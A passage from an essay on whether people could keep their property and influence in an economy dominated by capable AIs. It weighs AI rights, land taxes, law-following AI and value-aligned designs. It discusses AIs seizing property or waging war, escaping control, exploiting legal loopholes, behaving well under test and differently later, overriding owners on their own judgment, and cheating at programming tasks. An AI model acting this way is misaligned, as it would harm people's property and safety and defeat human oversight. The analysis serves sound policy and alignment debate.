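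Salib thought some monitoring could continue as law enforcement, or as a condition that AIs accepted in their contracts. If AIs owned property, they could also be fined for breaking rules, with shutdown as the last resort. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They also suggest requiring AIs to report how they use their computing power. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

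These rules might restrain an AI that wanted to keep trading. They are less useful when a developer finds that an AI has the wrong goals. At present the developer can retrain it immediately, but if the AI had rights, the developer might need its consent or a court order. Letting companies retrain AIs freely while protecting the AIs' savings wouldn't solve this, because an AI has little reason to save if its retrained successor will spend the money on something else.

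Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late, since weak AIs would remain easy to control. But developers can still correct mistakes easily while AIs are weak, which is a reason not to make correction harder.

Rights could also give an AI the money to become so powerful that it no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the war and make it more damaging. Their reply is only as convincing as their claim that conflict is otherwise practically certain. If developers could keep such an AI under control or fix its goals, granting it rights might create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

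### Owners with nothing left to sell

The woman with the house and the shares does no work, but she could rent her plot to an AI for solar panels, and both might benefit. Unlike a worker's labour, which ends if the worker is killed, the plot would keep producing power without her. The AI could therefore avoid paying rent by taking the land.

The proposal would protect her only if whoever took the land risked losing something else, possibly through war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources. Each side expects to get 40 percent from war, so both would prefer a peaceful settlement that gave them more than that. If the AIs instead had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent, they would expect to get about 98 percent, and would accept peace only if it left people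 with less than about 2 percent. Two percent of a much larger economy might be plenty, but this argument leaves open which people would get it.

A human owner might be safer if AIs still needed other people's work and those people would stop trading with AIs that robbed their neighbours. This would require a good deal of solidarity, because the AIs could offer the workers a share of what they took.

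If nobody's labour is worth anything, a human owner has to rely on Assadi's argument. It holds only if there are many AIs with different goals and property to lose, none can dominate the rest, they can't make a reliable pact that protects only AIs, and her title isn't easy to distinguish from theirs. Rights could give AIs something to lose, and sharing one property system with people might make her title harder to single out. But Salib and Goldstein's safety rules would treat AIs as a separate legal class, with special penalties and no general right to privacy. That could make the division between AIs and people clearer, when Assadi hopes rights would make it less clear. Lawmakers could limit this effect by keeping those rules out of property law, so that people and AIs used the same registers and had the same remedies for theft.

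## Could people keep their property rights and still lose their property?

Suppose that AIs never take anything by force. The register still lists the woman as the owner of her house and shares, and the courts hear any complaint she brings. Even so, she could lose most of the benefits of owning them. Her wealth could grow more slowly than the AIs', prices could rise beyond her means, a tax could make her plot too expensive to keep, a legislature could change what her title allows, or she could sign it away in a contract she didn't understand. Grace's and Assadi's arguments give little reassurance here, because they rely on other owners noticing a theft and fearing that they will be next, and owners don't react that way when a neighbour's investments do badly.

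### Falling behind

AIs could come to own most property without stealing any, as Assadi predicted on AXRP. Suppose people start with 90 percent of all wealth and AIs with 10 percent, and that people's wealth grows 5 percent a year while AIs' wealth grows 20 percent. After *t* years, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is (1/9) × (1.20/1.05)<sup>*t*</sup>. AIs own half of all wealth after about 16 years, and people own 1 percent after about 51.

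| Years | Human share of wealth | Manufactured goods people could buy, compared with the start | Goods in fixed supply people could buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 52% | 2.2 times as much | 0.57 times as much |
| 30 | 14% | 4.3 times as much | 0.16 times as much |
| 51 | 1% | 12 times as much | 0.011 times as much |

Human wealth has grown twelvefold by the end. The third column holds the prices of manufactured goods constant, so it understates the gain if abundance makes them cheaper. The last column applies if the price of anything in fixed supply rises in proportion to total wealth, which has grown about 1,100-fold. People could then buy only about a ninetieth as much land as they could at the start.

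The result depends on the gap between the growth rates. If AI wealth grew at 6 percent instead of 20, AIs would need about 230 years to reach half of all wealth. If both growth rates were equal, people would keep their 90 percent forever. An essay that Scott Alexander discusses on Astral Codex Ten assumes equal growth, on the grounds that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return.

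Even if people earned the same returns as AIs, their share of wealth would shrink if they spent more of their income. Someone who earns 20 percent on her capital and spends three-quarters of it has capital that grows at 5 percent. An AI has to pay for chips and electricity, but it might reinvest everything else.

Some owners may also earn higher returns than others. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. They add that private firms, which small investors can't easily buy into, now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Trammell and Patel are comparing rich and poor people, but AIs that invest could have the same advantages over human investors. They also note that AI could narrow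 the gap between large and small investors by making it easier to pool small savings.

Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses the landed aristocracy as a historical comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to own it too, but within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. Millidge thinks the new wealth came from kinds of capital they didn't own, and often from firms that began with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. The aristocrats couldn't easily have protected themselves by buying a share of everything, since even today an index fund holds mostly established companies and misses new ones.

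The landowners also couldn't charge each factory owner the full value of the site to him, because he knew far more than they did about what a factory could earn there. Even small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners started with the whole economy and kept 99 percent of their share in each round of growth, they would have about half the economy after 69 rounds. They would have less than 1 percent after seven rounds if they kept only half their share each time.

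Readers of the essay disputed the comparison. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still rich on average, and another replied that people notice only the families that survived. A stronger objection is that if people could build AIs that were both competitive and loyal, they would be like aristocrats served by a matching share of devoted industrialists and workers, and would have no reason to fall behind. The actual aristocrats depended on people with their own ambitions, so their history is evidence about owners in that position.

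### Rising rents

The growth example fits a person who owns shares and rents her home, but the woman owns her plot, so its value rises with everyone else's land and no landlord can raise her rent. She is still exposed to higher prices for whatever she has to buy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to computers and robots. High land prices have encouraged people to use less land, for example by building skyscrapers, and might eventually encourage machines to settle beyond Earth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that human and AI economies sharing one planet could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals.

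Automation doesn't always raise rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. In this model, rents rise only if total spending on the automated good falls. Suppose its price halves. If people buy 50 percent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it, so they have more left to bid for land and rents rise. If they buy three times as much, they spend more than before and rents fall. The model holds the amount of the basic resource fixed, so it leaves out the growth in wealth that drives up land prices in the example above.

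Song also derives a formula for how much of the fixed good, land, each group uses. A group uses a share (1 − *d*)*m* + *de* of the land, where *m* is its share of purchasing power from other sources, *e* is its share of land ownership, and *d* is the fraction of spending that goes to land once everyone has bought the automated good. If people had 1 percent of the purchasing power from other sources but still owned half the land, and *d* were 0.3, they would use about 16 percent of all land and rent the rest of their half to AIs. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations, but this one is easy to check by hand.

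Keeping the land would therefore make a large difference. People would also have agreed to every lease and received a good price. The loss would matter mainly if they later wanted the land back, or if so many people leased out their plots that the remaining residents had no neighbours.

### Taxes that only productive owners can pay

A land tax could force the woman to sell even though she owns her plot outright. Suppose an AI would pay $100,000 a year to put servers there, and the government taxes land at 80 percent of its rental value. The AI can pay the $80,000 tax from the servers' earnings. The woman earns nothing by living there, so she has to pay it from her dividends. If the tax starts at 2 percent of her income and rises by 20 percent a year while her income rises by 5 percent, it takes her whole income after about 29 years.

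She could sell, but the tax would also have lowered the price. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a plot that yields $100,000 a year is worth $2 million. After the tax, it yields $20,000 and is worth $400,000. As the tax approaches the full rental value, the price approaches zero, even though the deed hasn't changed and the AI next door pays the same rate.

A tax on matter or energy would be harder to escape, since a person can move to a smaller house but can't do without a body and food. If the rate were based on what a machine could produce from the same matter or energy, staying alive might cost more than most people earned from their investments.

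AIs have some reason to oppose these taxes, because they could someday become obsolete themselves and struggle to pay them out of savings. But people are used to rising taxes, and governments can raise them gradually, so no single increase would alarm other owners as much as the seizure of a house would.

### Voting and the city of mice

People could try to vote against such taxes, since they could still have all the votes even if they held only 1 percent of the wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that successful AI-run corporations will accumulate resources, but notes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Millidge likewise expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power.

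It is less clear how much those votes would achieve. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI gives society less incentive to care about people. A government that raised nearly all its revenue from AI companies would be reluctant to offend them, and its officials would probably ask AIs to draft the tax code. If AIs could vote and copy themselves freely, they could outnumber people within days and then lawfully amend the constitution.

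In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city legally owned and ruled by mice. These are literal mice, without human minds, and they make the city's big decisions by running over a board with different options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any such arrangement is too far from equilibrium to last, though they don't claim to know when it would end or what government would follow.

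The human residents might not need a revolution to take control of the city from the mice. Whoever writes the options the mice choose from can govern the city while obeying every decision they make. A human legislature that chose among AI-written bills it couldn't understand would be in a similar position to the mice.

The analogy assumes that owners can't understand offers, notice cheating or ask anyone for help, whereas people can do all of this to some extent. It also assumes that none of the stronger residents wants to serve the owners. If the city's police cared about mice as much as some people care about their dogs, the arrangement might last much longer. The mice also never had any power, while people would enter the transition with the existing wealth and institutions.

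Patel emphasises that last difference in *Give AIs a stake in the future*. People who wrote laws in the 1780s had no idea that companies would one day employ millions, yet the American government still governs Apple. People will at first own all the computers and capital and do the physical work that early AIs find difficult. Patel expects AIs that accept human law to outcompete any that try to build a separate economy, unless the law is too onerous. This is a good reason to expect human law to survive the early years, but a weaker one for later years, because the advantages he lists would shrink as AIs built their own factories. The comparison with Apple is also limited because Apple's managers are people, whom a court can imprison.

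### Signing it away

Lermen's worry about people signing their property away applies even to an AI that nominally respects ownership. An owner who couldn't understand a contract would have to judge it by how it was described to her. She could lose most of her wealth without any single contract looking like a disaster. If each of a hundred contracts cost her 1 percent of what she had left, she would end up with about 37 percent of her original wealth.

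Jefferson's plan for Cherokee land, as Assadi described it to Filan, shows how pressure can produce a lawful transfer. The government would offer ploughs or training in agriculture in return for most of the land, while making clear that refusal wasn't really an option. Assadi called this a "semi-coerced sale". Courts can cancel contracts made under duress or through undue influence, but only if someone can show what happened. A judge who understood the contract no better than the woman did would struggle to see how she had been tricked.

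She might also lose control without selling anything. Company boards generally decide whether to pay dividends, and an AI-run company could reinvest its profits for as long as it found good uses for them. Her shares would rise in value, but she would have to sell them to buy anything. Millidge argues that investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and that AI managers would widen this gap. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* considers the "agency rents" that AIs could collect, which are the extra pay an agent can extract because its employer can't fully monitor it. People could pay these rents and still be richer than before, but they would have less influence over the future.

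### Weak owners who kept their property

Many people who can't defend their property keep it for a long time. A child who inherits a fortune can't manage or defend it. Commonly, a guardian or trustee manages it for her, a court can demand to see the accounts, and most contracts she signs don't bind her. The child is a better comparison than the mice because her weakness is just as obvious, but the law responds by protecting her.

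Guardianship protects children's property partly because children grow up. A child cheated by a guardian may sue ten years later as an adult, and the judges were once children and often have children of their own. But people wouldn't grow up to become the equals of AIs.

Pensioners are also safer than their economic contribution would suggest, but they vote, and younger people love them and expect to grow old. Assadi puts little weight on this comparison, because people have special norms about the old. Pensions are easier to change than other property. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no accrued property right to Social Security benefits, so Congress may reduce them.

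Endowments have lasted longest. Some Oxford and Cambridge colleges have held land since the Middle Ages. English monasteries had also held land for centuries, until Parliament gave the smaller monasteries to Henry VIII in 1536. Over the next four years, the abbots of many larger ones signed deeds surrendering them to him under heavy pressure. The colleges educated men whom the Church and the state needed, which may help explain why they survived. All these cases suggest that weak owners can be secure for a long time if stronger parties care about them, need them or expect to be in their position, but very few show what happens when none of those reasons applies.

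### What safeguards could do

A trust would protect the woman from her own mistakes by letting someone more capable manage her property under a duty to act in her interest. But the trustee could abuse that control. In the 1920s, many Osage people in Oklahoma were rich because they held rights to a share of their tribe's oil income. Congress required guardians for many of them. The courts appointed these guardians but failed to stop a number of them, often local businessmen and lawyers, from overcharging or robbing the Osage.

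The law could also make some holdings inalienable, so that an owner couldn't sell them or lose them to creditors. Nobody could then trick the woman into selling her house. The General Allotment Act of 1887 provides some evidence that such protection helps people keep their property. It divided many American Indian reservations into individual plots, which the government was to hold in trust for 25 years. During that time, the owners couldn't sell the land and states couldn't tax it. Once the protection ended, many owners lost their plots through sales, debts and unpaid taxes. But Congress could remove the protection early, and in 1906 it let officials do so for owners they judged competent. Inalienability would also restrict the owner, who couldn't borrow against the house or sell it to move nearer her daughter.

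An AI adviser loyal to her would be most useful for avoiding bad contracts and poor investments. It would need to be roughly as capable as the AIs it dealt with, and she couldn't check its loyalty by reading its advice. It couldn't save her from a tax that everyone had to pay, except by warning her early enough to move.

Constitutional limits could protect people from losing their property to taxes, for example by exempting one home per person from land tax or by capping the total tax on a person's basic holdings. But such limits last only as long as the people with the power to amend them want to keep them. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895 because of the Constitution's rules on direct taxes, and the Sixteenth Amendment removed that obstacle in 1913. A broad limit would also restrict efforts to tax AI companies and share the wealth, so a narrow exemption for homes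 would be easier to defend.

### What the right was for

An AI could respect the form of the woman's rights by never altering a register, breaking a contract or evading a court order. It would have to do more to protect what those rights were for. Her deed is useful because it lets her live in her house and plan on staying there, but a tax she can't pay could force her out even if no one tampers with the deed. Her shares are useful because they give her an income and a small say in the company. She loses both if the company never pays a dividend and its managers ignore her vote.

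Protecting the purpose of ownership sometimes means restricting an owner's legal rights. A rule that stops a woman from selling her house keeps her housed by taking away one of an owner's ordinary powers. A trustee who refuses to hand over her capital may be protecting her from fraud, or may only be stopping her from spending her own money as she likes. Someone has to decide which purpose matters most, and an AI that decided for her would gain much of the control that ownership was supposed to give her.

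Whether the growth example is a disaster also depends on what property is for. If it is for comfort, people who become twelve times richer have done very well. If it is for keeping a home, they are safe as long as they keep the land and can pay the tax on it. But if they expected their wealth to give them a large say in how the world's resources were used, they have lost nearly all of that say by the fifty-first year.

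## Should an AI be built to obey property rules or to share human values?

An AI that protected the purpose of the woman's rights, and not only their form, would need to know and care about what she values. If builders could make such an AI, they might not need to teach it property rules. Robin Hanson argued roughly the reverse, that an AI with the right attitude to law would hardly need to share our values.

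### A country to retire in

Two conversations prompted Hanson to write "Prefer Law to Values" in 2009. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted, and most said weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own. At a workshop, about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

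If you had to leave your country for good, he wrote, you would look for a nation with people you already know and like, cheap goods, a demand for your skills, and protection against theft and violence. You wouldn't look for short, sickly people or choose a nation by how its inhabitants answer surveys about their values. He argued that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be able and law-abiding, since they would make good business partners. Once they are vastly more capable, we will be like retirees with no skills to sell, and what will matter most is that robots are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". Our savings should then buy us a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

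Hanson concedes that values matter a little, since newcomers who love your favourite hiking trail will crowd it, unhappy newcomers may revolt, and newcomers who can vote may change the law. He also hopes that robots will use the same law with humans as they use with each other. Assadi later developed this idea into the argument that each owner fears being robbed next.

The comparison describes well what retirees look for, but all the countries they choose among are full of human beings. People in different countries disagree about religion and authority, but almost anywhere a passer-by would help a child out of a canal. Retirees take this for granted, so they don't list it among their criteria. An AI indifferent to people could obey every law and still leave the child in the canal. Hanson's criteria also depend on the retiree having savings, so they don't help someone who arrives without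 any.

### What Grace conceded

In her reply, Katja Grace pointed out that "shared values" can mean two things. If you and I both love music, you want music for yourself and I want it for myself, so our shared taste helps neither of us much. Grace agreed with Hanson that this kind of sharing matters little. But people who want AI to share our values, she argued, mean that it should want you to have your music. She asked readers to compare the gains from trading with the world economy with the gains from an economy whose "most heartfelt wish" was to please them.

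The difference is large because trade is limited by a person's budget. If the woman with the house and the shares has an income of $100,000 a year, an economy that only trades with her will do at most $100,000 worth of work for her each year. An economy run by AIs that cared about her couldn't do everything she asked either, because they would care about other people too, but the limit would depend on everyone's needs, not her dividend.

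Grace nevertheless expected law to get more attention than values, and thought it should, because people can check whether someone follows a rule. A superhuman AI's actions may be hard to predict even if you know its values are good, just as a grandmaster's next chess move is harder to guess than a ten-year-old's even if you know who will win each game. If you can't predict what an AI with good values would do, you can't easily tell from its behaviour whether it has them. Companies are already hard to judge in this way. An inspector can find out whether a firm gave its workers toilet breaks, but nobody can work out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. Grace thought values may matter most, though, if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has any say in what happens.

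Rules are easier to check only if people can see when an AI breaks them. They would notice if an AI seized a house, but they might never notice a hundred slightly unfair contracts. Even if an AI follows the rules under supervision, people can't tell from that what it would do if nobody could punish it. Grace's argument therefore supports using rules to supervise AIs that society can still control, but it is less useful for deciding how to build an AI that society can't control.

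### Three designs and a warehouse of medicine

Builders could combine property rules and values in three ways:

- A *rule-only* AI respects property and has no other reason to consider people. The rule is a substitute for shared values, as in a strict version of Hanson's proposal.
- A *constrained* AI shares human values and works to promote them, but the property rule is a side constraint, so it may not take what belongs to someone else even in a good cause.
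- A *values-led* AI also shares human values. It respects property as a policy, because doing so usually serves those values, and it drops the policy when it no longer does.

Suppose a thousand people have a fatal infection, and one man owns a warehouse containing a thousand doses of the only cure. He won't sell at any price. An AI could open the warehouse tonight and deliver the doses, and nobody could stop it.

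The rule-only AI leaves the doses where they are and won't look for another way to help unless someone pays it to. In this case it is no worse than a law-abiding stranger. But if the AI owned the warehouse itself, it could let a thousand people die without violating anyone's property rights, and it would still be working as its builders intended.

The constrained AI doesn't take the doses either, but it spends the night looking for alternatives. It asks the man why he refuses and whether he would accept something other than money. It asks the government to requisition the doses, and it tries to make the drug itself. Drexler's factories might make that easy, and a patent might be the only obstacle left. A thousand lives could then depend on whether the rule's drafters counted patents as property. If everything fails, the AI lets the patients die, which many people would find monstrous. Robert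 Nozick, the philosopher who introduced the term "side constraint" in 1974, left open whether such constraints should give way to prevent a catastrophe.

The values-led AI considers taking the doses. A thousand lives easily outweigh one man's refusal, but the AI also has to consider how others would respond. If copies of it run everywhere, deciding to take the medicine here means deciding to take it in every similar case, and companies that expect this will develop fewer medicines. Hume's good man, who returns a fortune to a miser, reasons in a similar way. However, if AIs did all the research and nobody needed the prospect of profit to invent a cure, taking the medicine would no longer discourage invention. A values-led AI would therefore respect property less as the economy became more automated. Eventually, only the reasons that protect the grandmother's urn would remain, such as attachment,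 privacy and consent, and these are weak reasons for leaving medicine in a warehouse while people die.

All this assumes that the AI knows the facts. The owner may be refusing to sell because he has promised the doses to another thousand patients. A values-led AI would take that promise into account if it knew, but it might not find out in time. A constraint against taking property protects those patients even if nobody tells the AI about them.

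An exception for emergencies also gives people a reason to invent emergencies. Suppose a thousand people report one to an AI, only one of them is telling the truth, and the AI recognises 99 percent of the lies. It will still believe about ten liars, and so will wrongly take property from ten owners for each genuine rescue. If the rescue saves a thousand lives and the thefts are ordinary, the exception still does more good than harm. But if even one of those liars wanted the contents of a virus laboratory, the harm could far outweigh the good. The case for a strict rule therefore depends more on how bad the AI's worst mistake could be than on how many mistakes it makes.

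### Building AI to follow the law

Lawyers have developed the idea of a legal constraint furthest. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The paper calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Its main concern is their use by governments, because officials often can't be sued for lawless acts and because henchmen would carry out orders that human employees might refuse. For some government work, the paper would require an AI to pass a test of law-following before use.

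O'Keefe set out an earlier version of the idea in a 2022 post, *Law-Following AI 1*. He defined a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules, interpreted by legal methods, as if they applied to it as they do to a person. He never proposed that this set should include every law.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader use of law. An AI would follow legal rules, use judges' methods of interpretation to apply its other instructions, and work within structures borrowed from law, such as the duties an employee owes an employer. If it built a website, for example, it would respect copyright whether or not copyright law formally applied to AIs.

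Neither proposal supports the rule-only design. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that complements other methods, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that law need not be the only constraint on an AI besides loyalty to its user. The AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose still differs somewhat from the constrained AI in the medicine case, because it pursues its user's goals within the law rather than humanity's. It would look for a lawful way to get the doses if it worked for a hospital, but it would guard the warehouse if it worked for the owner.

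Following the law also differs from respecting property. Many legal systems let a person use someone else's property in certain emergencies and pay for it afterwards, so a law-following AI might sometimes be allowed to take the medicine. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI could decide hard cases by predicting how a court would rule, as long as it ignored its ability to bribe the judge or hide the evidence. They also doubt that an AI should avoid everything it thinks may be illegal, since we don't expect perfect compliance from people. They leave open how strictly it should follow each law, so they don't settle what it should do about the warehouse.

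Law can also take property away. A law-following AI would collect a land tax that forced the woman out of her house, and it would update the share register if a legislature validly cancelled her shares. Hanson's retiree wants neighbours who respect her property, but a law-following AI would respect it only as long as the law recognised it as hers.

Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, this one gives AIs legal duties without property or other rights. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars who met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal repeatedly objected that this might be unworkable. A fair hearing on whether an AI had broken the law might require a right to counsel or to an appeal. Because the AI would have no property to lose, it would also have to be law-abiding almost entirely by design.

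### Could the builders install good values instead?

Anyone who can make an AI obey property law can presumably give it a better goal instead. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, a defender of the proposal expected that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives. A reader replied that the question was whether builders do better by encoding laws or by encoding what people want, not whether some laws are better than nothing. The reader argued that an AI that followed human preferences would already obey any law that was obviously a good idea in all circumstances.

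One reply is that builders who could install any values would still have to choose which ones. O'Keefe and colleagues use an episode from early 2024 to show how badly that choice can go. Google had tried to make the people in its Gemini model's pictures more diverse. The model drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races. Many critics concluded that a few employees were imposing their politics on everyone else.

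Law avoids some of this trouble because people broadly agree that it is found in constitutions, statutes and court decisions, which are public. No list of moral principles is as widely accepted. Legal rules are also usually more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about them. People who disagree about whether the warehouse owner is a bad man can still agree on which court should decide whether he must give up the doses. Kolt and colleagues add that litigants have tested legal rules in real disputes for centuries, while the documents that AI companies write for their models offer only a few short examples of how to apply a principle such as fairness.

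Builders who want an AI to follow the law must still decide which country's law applies, which parts of it matter, and whether to read statutes by their wording or their purpose. The law's legitimacy also depends on the government that makes it. A law passed by an elected legislature and reviewed by independent judges has a good claim to obedience, but a dictator's decree doesn't, and an AI that followed his laws would help him confiscate his opponents' houses.

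The objection also concerns whether builders can instil obedience to law more reliably than values. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that O'Keefe and his co-authors never show that they can. An AI that follows the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to understand what the law is for, which in her view "collapses back into value alignment". Either kind might also behave well in tests and differently afterwards. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept much of this, since they say that current training can't guarantee a law-following AI.

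She is right that switching from values to law doesn't solve the problem of making an AI care about either. Her point about the spirit of the law is less damaging. Working out what a statute is for takes moral understanding, but a judge can apply a law she voted against, so an AI might follow a law's purpose without sharing it. Knowledge of the law is also easier to test. Testers can give an AI thousands of decided property cases and compare its answers with the courts', and they have nothing equally good for checking its values. However, an AI that knows the law may still not obey it.

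### Would humanity's considered values keep existing titles?

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a values-led AI should aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

Such an AI would probably protect the woman's house and the urn. Nearly everybody wants a home that strangers can't enter at will and wants to keep possessions like the urn, and it is hard to think of anything they could learn that would change their minds.

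Her shares would be less secure, because Yudkowsky's proposal counts people rather than shares. If one person in a hundred owned half of everything, those holdings would survive in full only if the other ninety-nine, after careful thought, wanted them to. Some might, because people often think that promises and gifts should stand even when they would gain from cancelling them. They might also fear the precedent of an AI wiping out accounts. But letting the owners keep their homes and compensating them generously would satisfy these concerns, which don't obviously require letting anyone keep half the galaxy. Whether such holdings are fair is a separate question, and people's considered views about it might never converge.

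If the shareholders' wishes and everyone else's didn't converge, an AI that acted only on agreed wishes would have no instructions. It would still have to take sides, because it would either protect the shareholders' accounts or let others empty them. Its designers would therefore have to choose which it does by default, and that choice might settle most of the dispute before the AI had consulted anyone.

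People's considered wishes might also include a strict rule. If they knew how easily an AI could misjudge an emergency, they might want it bound by a constraint that only people could change. An AI built to share human values would then bind itself to that constraint and could no longer drop it in a hard case.

### Lermen and Alexander on what "aligned" means

In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen doubts that a well-aligned AI would preserve the distribution of wealth at the moment AI takes off, because he considers that distribution arbitrary. He adds that the people racing to build AI, some of whom hope to be rewarded with galaxies, could just as easily end up with nothing.

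Scott Alexander replied in the comments that this was probably the wrong kind of alignment to imagine. An AI aligned with the moral good might redistribute everything, but it would be very hard to build, most alignment researchers aren't trying to build it, and companies have no reason to start. He saw a strong possibility that AI will instead follow its company's written specification in the spirit the company intended. The specification would resemble instructions for a good remote worker, such as serving users well, obeying national law, not embarrassing the company and deferring to some kind of board. Alexander doubted there would be time to change this approach before AI went from remote worker to superintelligence. The new economy would then grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value. The people in charge would be rich and have a stake in the existing order, and nobody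 would have time to replace it. He defended this as one scenario worth considering, and agreed it wasn't obvious that property rights would survive.

Another reader objected that today's models cheat at programming tasks, so they can't have absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that no form of alignment yet works in every situation, but that if people survive, some form will have worked. He saw no reason to think this one was less likely to succeed than the others. Lermen argued that a document written for chatbots has little relevance to a superintelligence, and that training a model on a document doesn't make the model understand it, let alone motivate the model to follow it. He added that under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as enforcers of law or morality, which he thought contradicted the hope that AI would uphold property rights.

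That last objection doesn't account for the difference between a constraint and a goal. A model can refrain from stealing without trying to stop others from stealing. Still, the woman needs somebody to stop the AIs that do steal, and a model that follows this instruction wouldn't step in unasked.

Lermen and Alexander could both be right. Lermen makes a claim about what a good AI would do with existing fortunes, and the discussion of considered values supports him, at least for very large ones. Alexander is more accurate about what companies are trying to build. But if he is right, the woman's shares are safe only as long as the specification protects them, and someone might rewrite it. When readers suggested that a chief executive could rewrite it for his own benefit, Alexander asked how easily the head of a hospital could get staff to poison the 1 percent of patients he disliked. His point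 was that too many employees would have to cooperate and keep quiet. One reader answered that a whole company might favour itself over the rest of the world, which wouldn't require anyone to deceive their colleagues.

People might also keep their wealth but have little power. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, a small committee of executives and officials controls the AIs. A reader pointed out that ordinary shareholders no longer seemed to matter. Alexander replied that they still have their wealth. The ending does include trillionaires, though they all rank below the committee.

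### What a small mistake would cost

Builders are unlikely to get any of these designs exactly right, so it matters what happens if they come close.

An AI built only to obey property rules has no reason to avoid harms the rules don't cover. Nobody owns the air, as Hume observed, so an AI that wanted to stop its machines rusting could remove the oxygen from the atmosphere without taking anyone's property. Lawyers could add clean air to the list of protected things, but only once someone had thought of the danger. An AI that cared even moderately about people would leave the oxygen alone without being told.

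If a constrained AI's rule were slightly too strict, most of the resulting harm would be visible. For example, a household robot might refuse to cross a neighbour's lawn to reach an injured child. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their account of the workshop that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Legislators often write rules without expecting anyone to apply them every time. A rule might also protect titles that nobody should hold. A constrained AI in 1850 would have refused to help a slave escape if its rule had copied the property law of the American South.

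The AI's good intentions could also lead it to exploit loopholes. Hernandez Delgado warns of the "nearest unblocked strategy", meaning the permitted action closest to the forbidden one. An AI forbidden to take the medicine might buy up the owner's debts, bankrupt him and buy the doses at auction. The patients' families would welcome this, but an AI that thought the woman's plot would make a good hospital site could do the same to her.

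A values-led AI would have freed the slave, but nothing would restrain it if its values were slightly wrong. Suppose its builders got everything right except that it gave no weight to people's attachment to particular objects. It might replace every urn in the world with a perfect copy whenever the original had some minor use elsewhere. It would expect no complaints and would interpret any it received as misunderstandings.

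Giving an AI both a property rule and good values offers some protection against theft. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the AI will steal only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of theft is 4 percent. But the same training would instil both, and if a flaw in that training always made them fail together, the chance would still be 20 percent. Hernandez Delgado's doubts about training suggest that the true figure is well above 4 percent. Builders would get more protection from safeguards that fail for other reasons, such as outside monitoring or limits on what the AI can reach. The property rule adds protection only against theft, since an AI with bad values could follow it and still use up the oxygen.

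Law-following AIs might also all make the same mistake at once. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one district judge's ruling changing how every such AI interprets the law. People usually take a while to act on a bad ruling, and some appeal before complying. If a judge wrongly decided that a certain kind of share certificate was void, AIs could remove thousands of shareholders from the registers before an appeal court reviewed the decision.

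## What would a rule to respect property have to say?

Anyone who builds an AI to respect property has to decide what the rule covers. Richard Bruns, who taught economics, agreed with Hanson that following rules matters more than having the right values. He proposed a very short rule, absolute respect for property, under which an AI would refuse to use or alter anything that nobody had given it. He thought this should keep people safe whatever the AI's goals were.

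His wording has one clear advantage over a rule against theft, which is that it would protect things nobody owns, such as the oxygen in the air. But it would also prohibit nearly every other action.

### A solar plant next door

Suppose a company gives an AI the field beside the woman's house and asks it to build a solar plant there. The AI never crosses her fence. But when the Sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, a row of panels 4 metres high casts a shadow about 23 metres long, and part of it falls on her vegetables. The dark panels warm the air that drifts over her garden, and dust from the lorries settles on her windows.

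On a strict reading, Bruns's rule forbids the plant, because shade, heat and dust all alter things that don't belong to the AI. It also forbids most other activity, since a computer warms the room around it and a loudspeaker moves air in other people's houses. The AI couldn't ask the woman for permission, because its message would use her phone before she had agreed.

A looser reading would forbid the AI only from entering her land or carrying things away. The AI could then keep her garden in permanent shade and cover her house with dust every summer.

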